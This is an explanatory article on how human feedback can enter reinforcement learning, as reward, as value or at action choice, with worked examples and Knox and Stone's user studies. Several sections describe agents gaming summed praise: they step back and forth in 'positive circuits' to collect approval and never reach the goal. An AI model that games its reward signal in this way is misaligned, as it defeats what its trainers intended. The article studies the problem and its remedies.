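# Human feedback in reinforcement learning: adding it to the reward or to the value estimate

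## Reward, value and the points where feedback can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and normally a designer writes the rule that produces it. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have also let people take part in the training. A person might watch the agent and press a button for good or bad, correct a movement, pick the better of two attempts, or wear electrodes that record the brain's response to an error. Each method produces a feedback signal, which is a number derived from a person's evaluation of the agent's behaviour.

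A designer can add that number to the reward, treat it as an estimate of how good an action is in the long run, or have the agent use it only when choosing actions. The same button presses can lead to different behaviour depending on which method the designer chooses.

### A robot in a corridor

A robot stands in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a charging dock beyond cell 3. The cell it occupies is the state, s. In every state it can take one of two actions, a, which are left and right. If it goes left in cell 1, it hits the wall and stays there. Reaching the dock gives a reward, r, of 10 and ends the attempt, and every other step gives 0. This is the task reward, which comes from the environment or the designer. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin".

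The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in cell 1 and always goes right has a return of 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so in cell 1 the robot has no reason to prefer right to left. Barto notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent acting only for immediate reward can reduce its access to later rewards.

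The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. For the policy "always go right", the value of stepping right is 8.1 in cell 1, 9 in cell 2 and 10 in cell 3. Stepping left from cell 2 has a value of 7.29, because the robot loses two steps. The state value, V(s), is the expected return when the policy also chooses the action in s. The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s).

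An action's advantage depends heavily on the policy. For a robot that always goes right, V in cell 2 is 9, so a step right has an advantage of 0 and a step left has one of −1.71. For a robot that chooses its direction by coin toss at every step, the action values in cell 2 are about 6.62 for right and 3.86 for left. V is their average, 5.24, so a step right has an advantage of +1.38, even though the action and its reward are the same as before.

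### The one-step update

The robot does not know any of these values at the start. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and corrects one estimate after each step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

The next state is s', the maximum is over the actions a' available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Each update moves the estimate towards the value target, r + γ max Q(s',a'). The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the target and the estimate. The target includes the agent's own estimate of the next state's value, and basing an update partly on existing estimates is called bootstrapping.

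Suppose all estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and the robot always goes right. On the first trip, nothing changes until the robot steps from cell 3 to the dock. The target is then 10, so Q(3,right) rises from 0 to 5. On the second trip, the step from cell 2 to cell 3 still earns no reward, but its target is now 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so Q(2,right) rises to 2.25. On the third trip, Q(1,right) rises too. The effect of anything else that enters the update as reward, including a person's approval, spreads back to earlier steps in the same way. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, differs only in its target, which uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the maximum.

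Actor-critic methods learn a policy, called the actor, and a value estimate, called the critic. The actor keeps a preference w(s,a) for each action and chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to that preference. The critic estimates only V(s). After each step, the critic computes the error δ = r + γV(s') − V(s). In the simple form given in Najar and Chetouani's 2020 survey, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, V(s) and w(s,a) then each change by a fraction of δ. The action becomes more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. When the critic's estimates are correct, δ equals the advantage on average, so the actor in effect learns from advantages.

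### From button presses to a feedback model

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) accept any signal of approval or disapproval that a program can convert to a single number, h, such as a button press or a spoken "yes" or "no". A common coding is +1 for good and −1 for bad. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) explains that repeated presses for the same action add up, so the sum also reflects how good or bad the person found it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes an actor-critic experiment that instead counted a press as +0.5 or −0.5 and silence as 0.

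A trainer's silence is hard to interpret. Knox and Stone make no update when h is 0, because the trainer may have looked away, or may have left, satisfied with the result. Counting silence as a reward of 0 instead treats it as a neutral verdict. Neither interpretation is safe in general. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues recount, the experimenters changed what trainers meant by silence just by telling them how the agent would interpret it, and the agent had to adjust its interpretation to perform well.

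People cannot press a button at every step for ever, so many systems fit a feedback model, H(s,a), which predicts what the person would say about action a in state s. Fitting it is ordinary regression. The program looks for the function that makes the sum of squared differences between h and H(s,a), over all past feedback, as small as possible. If a trainer praises the step right from cell 2 on three occasions and scolds it on one, the best prediction for that pair is 0.5. A system that learns as it goes can apply a small correction after each press:

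H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[h − H(s,a)]

In a task with many states, a linear model or neural network replaces the table, and its predictions extend to states where the trainer has given no feedback. Knox and Stone also wanted a model that could adapt to changes in the trainer's feedback, because they expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improves, though they had not tested this.

If the agent takes several steps a second, a press arrives after the behaviour that prompted it, and the program has to work out which steps it concerns. The usual method uses a probability distribution of human reaction delays. Each recent step gets credit equal to the probability that the person was reacting to the interval in which the step took place. If delays are spread evenly between 0.28 and 4 seconds, a step that began two seconds before the press and ended one second before it gets 1/3.72 of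 the credit, or about 27 per cent. The fit can then compare h with the credit-weighted sum of the predictions for recent steps, or weight each step's squared error by its credit. The choice of distribution can affect performance greatly. Poole and Lee report that in an Atari bowling game this even spread led to good performance, while a gamma distribution, which is skewed, did far worse.

### What a press measures

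Reward describes a single step. When the robot steps right from cell 1, the task reward is 0. A person who watches the same step will probably press "good" because the robot is heading for the dock. Knox and Stone built their method on the observation that an attentive trainer weighs an action's long-term effects before pressing. In their account, the press therefore labels the action directly, and H is not an exact replacement for a reward function. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a paper on robotic manipulation, makes the same contrast and treats fitting H as equivalent to learning the action values of the best policy. If that is right, a learner that sums presses over future steps counts the future twice, because each press already includes the trainer's judgment of long-term effects.

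However, the argument does not show that H is an action value. Najar and Chetouani object that action values also reflect how near the goal is, through discounting, whereas a person's feedback expresses only a local preference about the last action. In the corridor, a trainer may well give +1 for a step right in every cell, while the action values are 8.1, 9 and 10. When buttons are their only channel, trainers also use them to guide the agent's next action, not just to evaluate past ones. Knox and Stone's account of the attentive trainer was an insight about how people teach, not a measurement of what their button presses track. Researchers have built systems on each of the competing interpretations of feedback.

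### Where the model can enter

H can enter the update and the actor-critic rule in five places. In the formulas below, β weights the feedback signal relative to what the agent learns from task reward.

| Place | Rule with feedback | What keeps its usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | r becomes r + βH(s,a) | The rest of the update, the choice of action |
| Value target | H(s,a) replaces the target, or the value becomes Q(s,a) + βH(s,a) | The task reward |
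| Starting values | Q(s,a) starts at βH(s,a) instead of 0 | The reward, the update, the choice of action |
| Choice of action | The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + βH(s,a) | The reward, the update |
| The policy's own update | w(s,a) moves by a fraction of h or H(s,a) | The probability rule that turns preferences into actions |

Adding the feedback term βH(s,a) to the value target r + γ max Q(s',a') is the same as adding it to the reward r, and bootstrapping will then carry it back to earlier states. For feedback to count as a judgement of long-run worth, H has to replace the whole target or be added to a value that the agent has learned from task reward alone.

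Starting values mainly affect early learning. If the agent stores values in a table and keeps updating them for every state, experience gradually overwrites the starting values. Where feedback enters at other points, the designer often reduces its influence by shrinking β during training, so that the task reward ultimately determines what the agent learns.

Instead of adding the two numbers when choosing an action, the agent can take the action that H rates highest with probability β (or always, if β exceeds 1) and otherwise follow its own values. Both methods change the agent's experience but leave the update rule unchanged. For example, if feedback steers a robot to the right, the robot visits the dock sooner, and its action values change because of what it finds there.

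Feedback that goes directly to the actor is often used without a model. The raw press h replaces the δ of an ordinary actor-critic, so the learner treats the press as something like an advantage. When there is no task reward, H can serve alone as the reward, the value function or the basis of the policy.

### Three kinds of shaping

Najar and Chetouani sort these methods by the stage of learning that the person influences. Reward shaping changes the reward function, value shaping changes the value function, and policy shaping changes the policy. They describe all three for evaluative feedback, and under policy shaping they include methods that add H only when the agent chooses an action. A fourth strategy, decision biasing, covers advice that influences the agent's choice of action without any model of the adviser. Researchers have used it mainly with instructions and hints about what to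 do next. Knox and Stone use "shaping" as animal trainers do, to mean rewarding successive approximations to the desired behaviour, while in much of reinforcement learning it means only an extra reward.

Authors define these categories differently and disagree about where TAMER belongs. In this method, developed by Knox and Stone, the agent takes the action with the highest H. Poole and Lee interpret it as reward shaping with a discount factor of 0. Zhang and colleagues recognise only two categories, feedback as reward and feedback as value, and put TAMER under value.

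This disagreement is mostly about wording. The correction rule for H is the one-step update with h in place of r and γ set to 0. When learning is myopic in this way, reward and action value are the same, so both descriptions fit the same program.

Other differences in classification are harder to dismiss. Advise is a method that turns counts of "right" and "wrong" labels into a probability that an action is good, then multiplies it by the probability that the agent would choose that action without the feedback. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) lists Advise as policy shaping, while Zhang and colleagues list it two years later under feedback as reward. The later classification fits the formula poorly, because the formula combines two action probabilities and never sums a label over time. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and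 Igarashi, 2020) treats removing "bad" actions from an agent's options as a change to how it explores, not to its policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) classifies methods by whether they add to the task reward, replace it, reassign it across time steps or goals, or leave it alone and act elsewhere, for instance on the choice of action.

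How an algorithm uses human feedback shows where the feedback enters more reliably than the name given to it. When feedback is used as reward, it is added to the reward and the learner sums it over future steps. When feedback is used as value, the learner treats it as a judgement of an action's long-run worth and does not sum it again. When feedback is used at action choice, it changes which action the agent picks but does not change the reward or the value update.

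## What the same signal does at each entry point: a worked example

A task with three states, A, B and G, is enough to show how the three uses of feedback differ. The robot starts in A, where its only action is to step to B. From B it can step back to A or go on to the goal G, which ends the attempt. The task reward is 1 for reaching G and 0 for every other step, and γ is 0.9. A person gives a feedback signal h of 0.5 for each step towards the goal (from A to B, or from B to G) and 0 for a step back. We assume the person is always consistent, the feedback model H has learned these numbers exactly, and the weight β is 1.

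The only decision in this task is at B. Without feedback, going on from B is worth 1. Stepping back delays the goal by two steps, so it is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The task reward alone favours going on by 0.19.

### Feedback as reward

If the designer adds H to the reward, finishing from B is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A robot that goes back and forth for ever gets 0 for each step back and 0.5 for each return to B. Starting from B, its return is

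0 + γh + 0 + γ³h + … = γh/(1 − γ²) = 0.45/0.19 ≈ 2.37

This is more than 1.5, so a robot that maximises its return never finishes. The person never praised the step back, and it is worth taking only because it lets the robot be praised again for stepping from A to B.

Q-learning falls into this loop quickly. Nothing in the task is random, so the learning rate α can be 1, and each update sets an estimate equal to its target. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the robot goes straight to G twice. The estimates are then 1.85 for the step from A and 1.5 for finishing from B. On the third trip, the robot tries the step back once as an experiment. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 1.85 = 1.665, which is higher than the 1.5 for finishing. From then on, the robot steps back whenever it follows its own estimates, and each circuit raises the value of stepping back, to 1.80, then 1.91, and eventually 2.37.

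The loop wins when γh/(1 − γ²) is greater than 1 + h. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in h gives

h(γ² + γ − 1) > 1 − γ²

At γ = 0.9, the inequality becomes h > 0.19/0.71, or about 0.27. No positive h satisfies it if γ² + γ − 1 is zero or negative, which happens when γ is at or below (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. At such a low γ, the discounted praise from looping forever is worth no more than the single h for finishing, and finishing also brings the task reward.

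| Discount factor γ | Smallest h at which looping wins |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | none |
| 0.7 | 2.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 |

These thresholds are for a goal reward of 1 and grow in proportion to it. At γ = 0.99, an ordinary setting for a coded reward, praise worth one-fiftieth of the goal reward is enough to keep the robot from finishing. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) calls such loops "positive circuits" and reports that most of the trainers in one user study created them.

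A penalty for stepping back removes the problem. If the person gives −h for that step, the loop is worth −h + γh − γ²h + … = −h/(1 + γ), which is negative for every γ, while finishing is still worth 1 + h. At γ = 0.9 and h = 0.5, a penalty of 0.165 is enough, so the person could leave two-thirds of the backward steps unpunished (counted as 0) and H would still average low enough. At γ = 0.99 and the same h, the penalty has to be at least 0.465, so the person can miss only about 7 per cent of the backward steps.

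The loop beats finishing in this example because the correct action at B ends the feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) argues that if a trainer gives 1 when the agent's action matches a target policy and 0 when it does not, the target policy has the highest summed feedback. An agent that always matches collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, and every mismatch removes a term. The person in the example gives the same kind of feedback, at half the size, but the argument needs a sum that runs for ever. If the robot stayed at G and the person went on approving at every step, finishing from B would be worth 1 + 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 6, which is more than the loop would be worth.

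### Feedback as value and at action choice

A robot that uses H as the value picks the action with the highest H. At B, going on has an H of 0.5 and stepping back has 0, so the robot goes to G. Any positive h gives the same result, whatever γ is. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) also interprets such feedback as samples of the best policy's action values. In the example, H (0.5 and 0) does not match those values (1 and 0.81), but it puts the two actions in the same order, and the robot uses only the order.

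If H is used only to choose actions, a robot that has learned the true task values compares 1 + 0.5 with 0.81 + 0 and goes on to G. On its first trip, when all its values are still 0, it compares 0.5 with 0 and also goes on to G.

| Use of H | Going on from B | Stepping back from B | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | 1 | 0.81 | go on |
| Feedback as reward | 1.5 | 2.37 | step back |
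| Feedback as value | 0.5 | 0 | go on |
| Feedback at action choice | 1.5 | 0.81 | go on |

Going on scores 1.5 whether H is a reward or is used only to choose actions. The score for stepping back differs between the two cases because it includes future praise only when H is a reward.

The result depends on what the person means by the signal. Suppose a trainer in the earlier three-cell corridor reports only the immediate reward, so every step gets 0 except the one into the dock. H is then 0 for both actions in cell 1, and a robot using TAMER, which picks the action with the highest H, has no reason to go right. Q-learning handles the same feedback well because it sums the rewards itself. Shah and colleagues tested both methods on a 10-by-10 grid, with ten agents for each method and 150 attempts per agent. Q-learning did well with this kind of feedback, and TAMER did badly.

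### Adding H to the value target

A designer who has seen the loop might decide to treat feedback as value by adding H to the value target instead of the reward. With one-step updates, as noted earlier, this changes nothing. To see why, write Q' for the highest estimate in the next state. Then

(r + βH) + γQ' = (r + γQ') + βH

The left side is the target when H is part of the reward, and the right side is the ordinary target with H added afterwards. These are equal, so two programs that start with the same estimates and have the same experience make the same correction at every step. Their tables therefore stay identical throughout training, and they choose the same actions.

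In the example, the second program's target for the step from A to B is (0 + 0.9 × 1.5) + 0.5 = 1.85, and stepping back from B to A then gets 0.9 × 1.85 = 1.665. Both values are the same as before. The praise for leaving A has become part of A's value, which the next update at B uses.

The equality holds only if both programs use H in the same one-step update, in the same units and at the same moment. Several common features of learning systems break one of these conditions.

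**Replacing the target.** If the target is H alone, the term γQ' disappears and feedback does not pass from one state to another. Najar and Chetouani trace this practice to Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), who set the discount factor to zero so that feedback served as an immediate judgement of each action. A designer can also replace only part of the target, for example by averaging H with r + γQ'. The average is ½(r + H) + 0.45Q', so the program behaves as if H were a reward and the discount factor had fallen from 0.9 to 0.45. Because 0.45 is below 0.618, praise for progress cannot produce the loop, however large the praise is.

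**Keeping H in a separate estimate.** Feedback also stays out of the sum if the program stores H apart from Q and never uses it in a target. The DQN-TAMER method combines TAMER with a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) introduces the person's feedback as an extra reward function and calls the approach reward shaping. However, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes the system as a DQN agent and a TAMER agent that train in parallel, with the program averaging their policies to reach a decision. In that arrangement, the DQN's values never include H.

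"Adding H to Q" is ambiguous for the same reason. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways of combining H with task reward, and three of them fit that phrase. One adds H to Q only when the agent picks an action. Another trains Q to match H before learning begins. The third adds H wherever the program uses Q, including inside the update, where the error becomes

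r + γ[Q(s',a') + βH(s',a')] − [Q(s,a) + βH(s,a)]

Here the program adds H to the target and also subtracts H for the current action. If H stays fixed, the sum Q + βH follows the ordinary update for the task reward. When the values are stored in a table, this sum settles at 1 for going on and 0.81 for stepping back, as if βH had only set the starting values. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, call this version Q augmentation and note that it is nearly equivalent to a form of potential-based shaping, an added reward designed to leave the best policy unchanged.

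**Multi-step returns.** Many programs build the target from several real steps before using an estimate. With two steps the target is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²Q'', where Q'' is the highest estimate in the state the robot reaches after both steps. Suppose a robot steps from B to A and returns to B. If H is part of each reward, the target for stepping back is 0 + 0.45 + 0.81 × 1.5 = 1.665, and the robot still loops. If the program adds H only once, for the action it is updating, the target leaves out the praise for leaving A and is 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 1.5 = 1.215. This is below 1.5, so the robot goes to G.

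The Knox and Stone experiments of 2010 and 2012 used Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that passes each step's error back to earlier actions with decreasing weight. Adding H to the error before it spreads is still the same as adding it to the reward, but adding H only to the latest action's correction is different, because earlier actions then receive that praise only through bootstrapping.

A DQN normally clips each reward to the range from −1 to 1. If the program adds H before clipping, the reward for finishing falls from 1.5 to 1, while the praise of 0.5 for leaving A doesn't change. Looping then yields a higher return than finishing when h exceeds 0.19/0.9, or about 0.21, instead of 0.27. If the program adds H to the target after clipping the reward, the reward for finishing stays at 1.5 and the threshold at 0.27.

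Some programs clip the whole target. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm with a reward of −1 for every step on which the goal was not met and 0 otherwise. They clipped the targets to the range of possible values, from −1/(1 − γ) to 0, or −50 to 0 at their γ of 0.98. If a designer added praise before this clipping, no amount of it could raise a loop's value above 0, which is also the value of success, so a loop could at most tie with success. Praise added after the clipping would not be limited in this way.

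**Rescaling.** Suppose the goal reward is 10 and the program divides all rewards by 10 to keep the numbers small. If the designer adds a feedback signal of 0.5 to the reward before the division, it shrinks to 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.27, and the robot finishes. If the designer adds it to the target after the division, it stays at 0.5 and the robot loops.

Designers sometimes scale the feedback to match the quantity they add it to. Action values can be many times larger in magnitude than single rewards. In the robot-arm task, rewards lie between −1 and 0, while values can reach −50. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) scale a decoded brain signal this way in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*. They found that the signal helped when added to action values but not when added to rewards. This does not contradict the identity, because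 the signal was scaled differently in the two cases.

Many programs store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If H is part of the stored reward, it stays as it was when the step was recorded. Suppose the person first gives 0 for a step back and later switches to −0.5. The loop still gives a net gain until about a third of the stored backward steps carry the new label, which is when the average penalty reaches 0.165. A program that looks up the current H each time it builds a target applies the new penalty to every stored backward step immediately.

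Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) faced this problem in *PEBBLE*, where they fitted a reward model to a teacher's preferences between short clips of behaviour. Each change to the model left the buffer full of outdated rewards, which can make learning unstable, so they rescored the entire buffer after every change. In a test with a simulated four-legged walker and 1,400 preference labels, rescoring improved performance considerably. It also restores the identity, because the stored rewards match the current model again.

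Relabelling can also make the two methods give different results. Andrychowicz and colleagues replay each attempt as if the robot had been pursuing a different goal, often the state in which it ended up, and recompute the rewards to match. Suppose an attempt in the example ends with a step back to A. In the replay, A becomes the goal, so that step counts as a success. If the program recomputes the reward from the task alone, H is lost. If it adds H to the target afterwards, the robot still gets 0.5 for leaving A, although the person gave that praise when the goal was G.

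### How an error in H spreads

A model fitted to a few hundred button presses will be wrong in places. If H is part of the reward, each action's value contains the errors of all the steps that follow it:

error in Q = β(e₁ + γe₂ + γ²e₃ + …)

Here e₁ is the error in H for the action itself, e₂ the error for the next one, and so on. Errors of opposite sign partly cancel, but a consistent bias accumulates. If H is too high by e at every step, an endless path gains e/(1 − γ), which is 10e at γ = 0.9 and 100e at γ = 0.99. A path that soon reaches the goal gains much less, so even this uniform bias favours putting off the goal.

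One wrong entry in H can also change the robot's decision in a different state. Suppose the person gives only 0.2 for each step towards the goal, which is below the threshold. Finishing from B is worth 1.2 and looping is worth 0.18/0.19 ≈ 0.95, so the robot finishes. Now suppose H is too high by 0.1 for the step from A to B, the robot's only option in A, and correct everywhere else. Looping is then worth 0.27/0.19 ≈ 1.42, so the robot never finishes.

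With feedback as value, the same error does not affect the choice at B, because that choice depends only on the entries for B. To reverse it, errors in those entries would have to close the gap of 0.2 between the two actions. If the robot uses H only when choosing actions and has learned the true task values, the gap is 0.39, because the task reward adds 0.19.

A mistake confined to one decision can still greatly reduce the return if the robot faces that decision repeatedly. Shah and colleagues prove that the loss in return is at most Wδ, where W bounds the size of the task's values. δ is the total difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of a best policy, summed over the states that the best policy visits, with later visits discounted. If the robot wrongly steps back from B one time in ten, δ is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so with W = 1 the loss is at most 0.18. The actual loss,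 starting from A, is about 0.02, because a robot that steps back once usually finishes on its next try. If it steps back every time, it loses the entire return of 0.9.

In the last case, H has the two actions at B the wrong way round, with 0.5 for stepping back and 0 for going on. A robot that uses H as the value then loops until someone corrects the model. A robot that uses H only at action choice, and has learned the true task values, compares 1 with 0.81 + 0.5β, so it recovers once the designer has reduced β below 0.38. But if it has never reached G, all its task values are still 0, and any positive β sends it back to A. It then needs an occasional random action to reach G and discover the reward there.

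## Feedback summed as reward: loops and discounting

A loop like the one between A and B appeared in an early experiment with a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used Sarsa(λ) to train an agent to balance and then to ride to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

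In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) shows that penalizing the agent for every step does not always prevent such a loop. If each ordinary step gives a reward of −1 and the designer adds 3 when the step is towards the goal, the agent gains 2 by stepping forward and loses 1 by stepping back, so it still gains 1 each time it does both.

Randløv and Alstrøm wrote the bicycle's reward rule, so they could change it. When a person gives the reward by pressing buttons, whether loops arise depends on how people give praise and blame.

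### Trainers praise more than they blame

Many early systems let a person control the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) examined whether human feedback is compatible with the reward that reinforcement learning algorithms expect, by having untrained people teach a simulated robot a new task. In a later study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals during the first quarter of training, when the agent usually performs worst. Over the full sessions, 69.8 per cent of signals were positive.

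Knox and Stone, who cite these figures in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same tendency in their own records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents. Of these, 27 had trained an agent to play Tetris and 19 to solve mountain car, a task in which a simulated car has to drive back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Forty-five trainers gave more praise than blame in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the trainers of the eight Tetris agents that could not clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than blame.

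These trainers had no particular reason to limit their praise, because generous praise cannot send a TAMER agent into a loop as long as the right action gets the most. But it can make an agent that sums feedback prefer a loop to the goal. At γ = 0.99, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth about 50, which may well exceed the praise for reaching the goal. At γ = 1, the loop's value is infinite.

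### Nineteen trainers' feedback in mountain car

Knox and Stone first tested this with feedback that people had already given. For each of the 19 mountain-car trainers, they fitted a model H to the trainer's records, froze it and used it as the only reward for a new agent. The agent learned by a form of Sarsa(λ) that could look up to three steps ahead. It made 4,000 attempts at the task with each of 15 discount factors between 0 and 1, and any attempt that had not succeeded after 400 steps ended there.

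At γ = 1, the car never reached the top in time during the last 500 attempts with any of the 19 models, which is the worst possible performance. At γ = 0.99, the same was true of 18 models. With every model, the agent collected more total predicted feedback from H per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, and learning to collect more praise made it worse at the task.

Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five were going around in loops. The learning curves at γ = 1 show that agents often drove well at first and then quickly dropped to the worst score. This is probably because early value estimates reflect only the next few presses, and agents come to prefer the loop only after bootstrapping has propagated the praise further back.

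An obvious weakness of the experiment is that the trainers had been teaching agents with γ = 0, and a trainer who sees an agent circling to collect praise might stop praising it.

### Live trainers and VI-TAMER

In the next experiment, people trained each agent live, with the discount factor being tested. They had to teach a simulated robot frog to find water as fast as possible in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. The frog took a step about every 0.8 seconds. Trainers decided for themselves what to praise, pressing one key to give +1 and another to give −1, and rapid presses made the signal stronger. Knox and Stone recruited the trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and offered 25 per cent more pay to those whose robots finished in the best half.

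The agent used a method called VI-TAMER. It fits H as TAMER does, but chooses actions by value iteration, a standard way to compute values when the program already knows where each action leads. Several processes run at the same time:

1. The agent takes an action, and the program stores the state and action with a label of 0.
2. When the trainer presses a key, the program divides the press among recent steps, assuming reaction delays spread evenly between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds.
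3. Once a step is too old to receive more credit, the program moves H(s,a) towards its label. A step that drew no press keeps the label 0, so silence counts as a neutral verdict.
4. Every 20 milliseconds, the program updates the value of every cell in the maze:

   V(s) ← max [H(s,a) + γV(s')]

The maximum is over the actions a, and s' is the cell that a leads to. If an action's outcome is partly random, the program averages V over the possible next states.
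5. At its next step, the agent takes the action with the highest H(s,a) + γV(s').

The program makes about 40 sweeps through the maze for each step the agent takes, so the values reflect a change in H within a few steps. An agent that avoids the goal therefore probably does so because this maximises the predicted feedback, not because it has learned too slowly. At γ = 0, the term γV(s') disappears and the method becomes TAMER.

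Knox and Stone recruited ten trainers for each discount factor γ. They removed incomplete records and trainers who had given almost no feedback, which left 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 trainers at γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Training stopped when the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. The counts of successful agents below are inferred from the group sizes and published p-values.

| Discount factor γ | Trainers | Agents that reached the goal five times | Difference from γ = 0 |
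|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | p = 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | p = 0.03 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | p = 0.0006 |

The group at γ = 0.99 fits the same decline. Each group had seven to ten people, so the exact rates are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 10 out of 10 and 1 out of 7.

In every group that contained failures, each agent that never reached the goal had a higher ratio of praise to blame than any agent that did. The highest ratio at which an agent still succeeded fell as γ rose. More failure at higher ratios is expected when feedback is summed as reward, because more praise creates more loops worth repeating. If praise simply followed good performance, the successful agents would have had the higher ratios.

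Some trainers seem to have noticed that praise was not working. All ten trainers at γ = 0 gave more praise than blame, as did five of the eight at γ = 0.7, but most of those at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 gave more blame. One trainer at γ = 0.9 wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. The positivity bias is therefore not fixed, since people can shift towards blame when praise fails, though here the shift was usually too small to correct the agent's behaviour.

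Because the maze has a limited number of cells, Knox and Stone could check each trainer's final H for any circuit with a positive total. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83 per cent. (A preview in the same article gives 86.6 per cent, which does not match this count.) Half of the trainers who gave mostly blame still created such a circuit. The seven trainers whose models had none all gave less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of blame.

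None of those seven came from the group at γ = 0, so all ten trainers in that group had created a loop that would have trapped an agent at γ = 1. Yet all ten of their agents reached the goal five times. Their feedback was good enough to teach the task as long as the agent did not sum it.

### What the discount factor decides

At γ = 0, the agent's behavior depends only on how H ranks the actions available in the current state, so the agent behaves no differently if a trainer presses the key twice as often in one corridor as in another.

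As γ rises, the agent also compares states by how much feedback it expects to collect after reaching them. The extra presses in the first corridor make that corridor attractive in itself. H is therefore used as an action value at γ = 0 and more like a reward as γ approaches 1, even though the presses and the fitting procedure are the same.

When the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, the number of future steps that matter is roughly 1/(1 − γ). This is about 3 at γ = 0.7, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. With steps of 0.8 seconds, that is roughly 3, 8 and 80 seconds of the trainer's feedback.

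Designers were keeping this horizon short before anyone explained why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, an earlier paper by Knox and Stone on the same two experiments, lists the discount factors that previous projects used. TAMER used 0 and most others used values between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas designers who code a reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. One project, which trained the controller of an artificial limb, used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds. A reward one second ahead was 200 steps away and kept about 13% of its value (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). That agent discounted future reward more steeply per second than the maze agents did at γ = 0.7.

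Knox and Stone concluded that agents should discount human feedback heavily in tasks that end at a goal, and they suspected that γ = 0 would be best in most other tasks that have an end. But an agent with γ = 0 can learn only which action to take in each state, so the trainer has to teach every part of the route. An agent that looks further ahead could in principle learn from a reward for the goal alone, and might find a better route than its trainer knows.

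One way to keep a high γ and avoid loops is to make all feedback negative, so that the agent learns to finish quickly. Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every way of ending the task is a success. They also pointed out that their argument for a low γ depended on the task having an end, and proposed testing tasks without one.

### A task that never ends

Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, repeated the maze experiment with one change. When the agent reached the goal, the program treated this as a move back to the start, so the value of reaching the goal included all the feedback still to come. This made the task continuing rather than episodic, meaning that it was no longer divided into separate attempts.

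In an episodic task, feedback that is too high at every step favours a loop over a path that ends. Making the task continuing removes this penalty for finishing. No path ends, so the excess adds the same amount to every path and doesn't change the agent's preferences.

A trainer who is generous overall then does no harm, but still has to tell good steps from bad ones. The route to the goal is now a loop too, and when γ is close to 1 the agent in effect chooses the loop with the most feedback per step. If the robot in the A-B-G example returned to A after reaching G, it would keep going forward, because that would earn praise at every step, while stepping back would earn it only at every second step. If a trainer praised a detour more heavily than the route to the goal, the agent would still take the detour.

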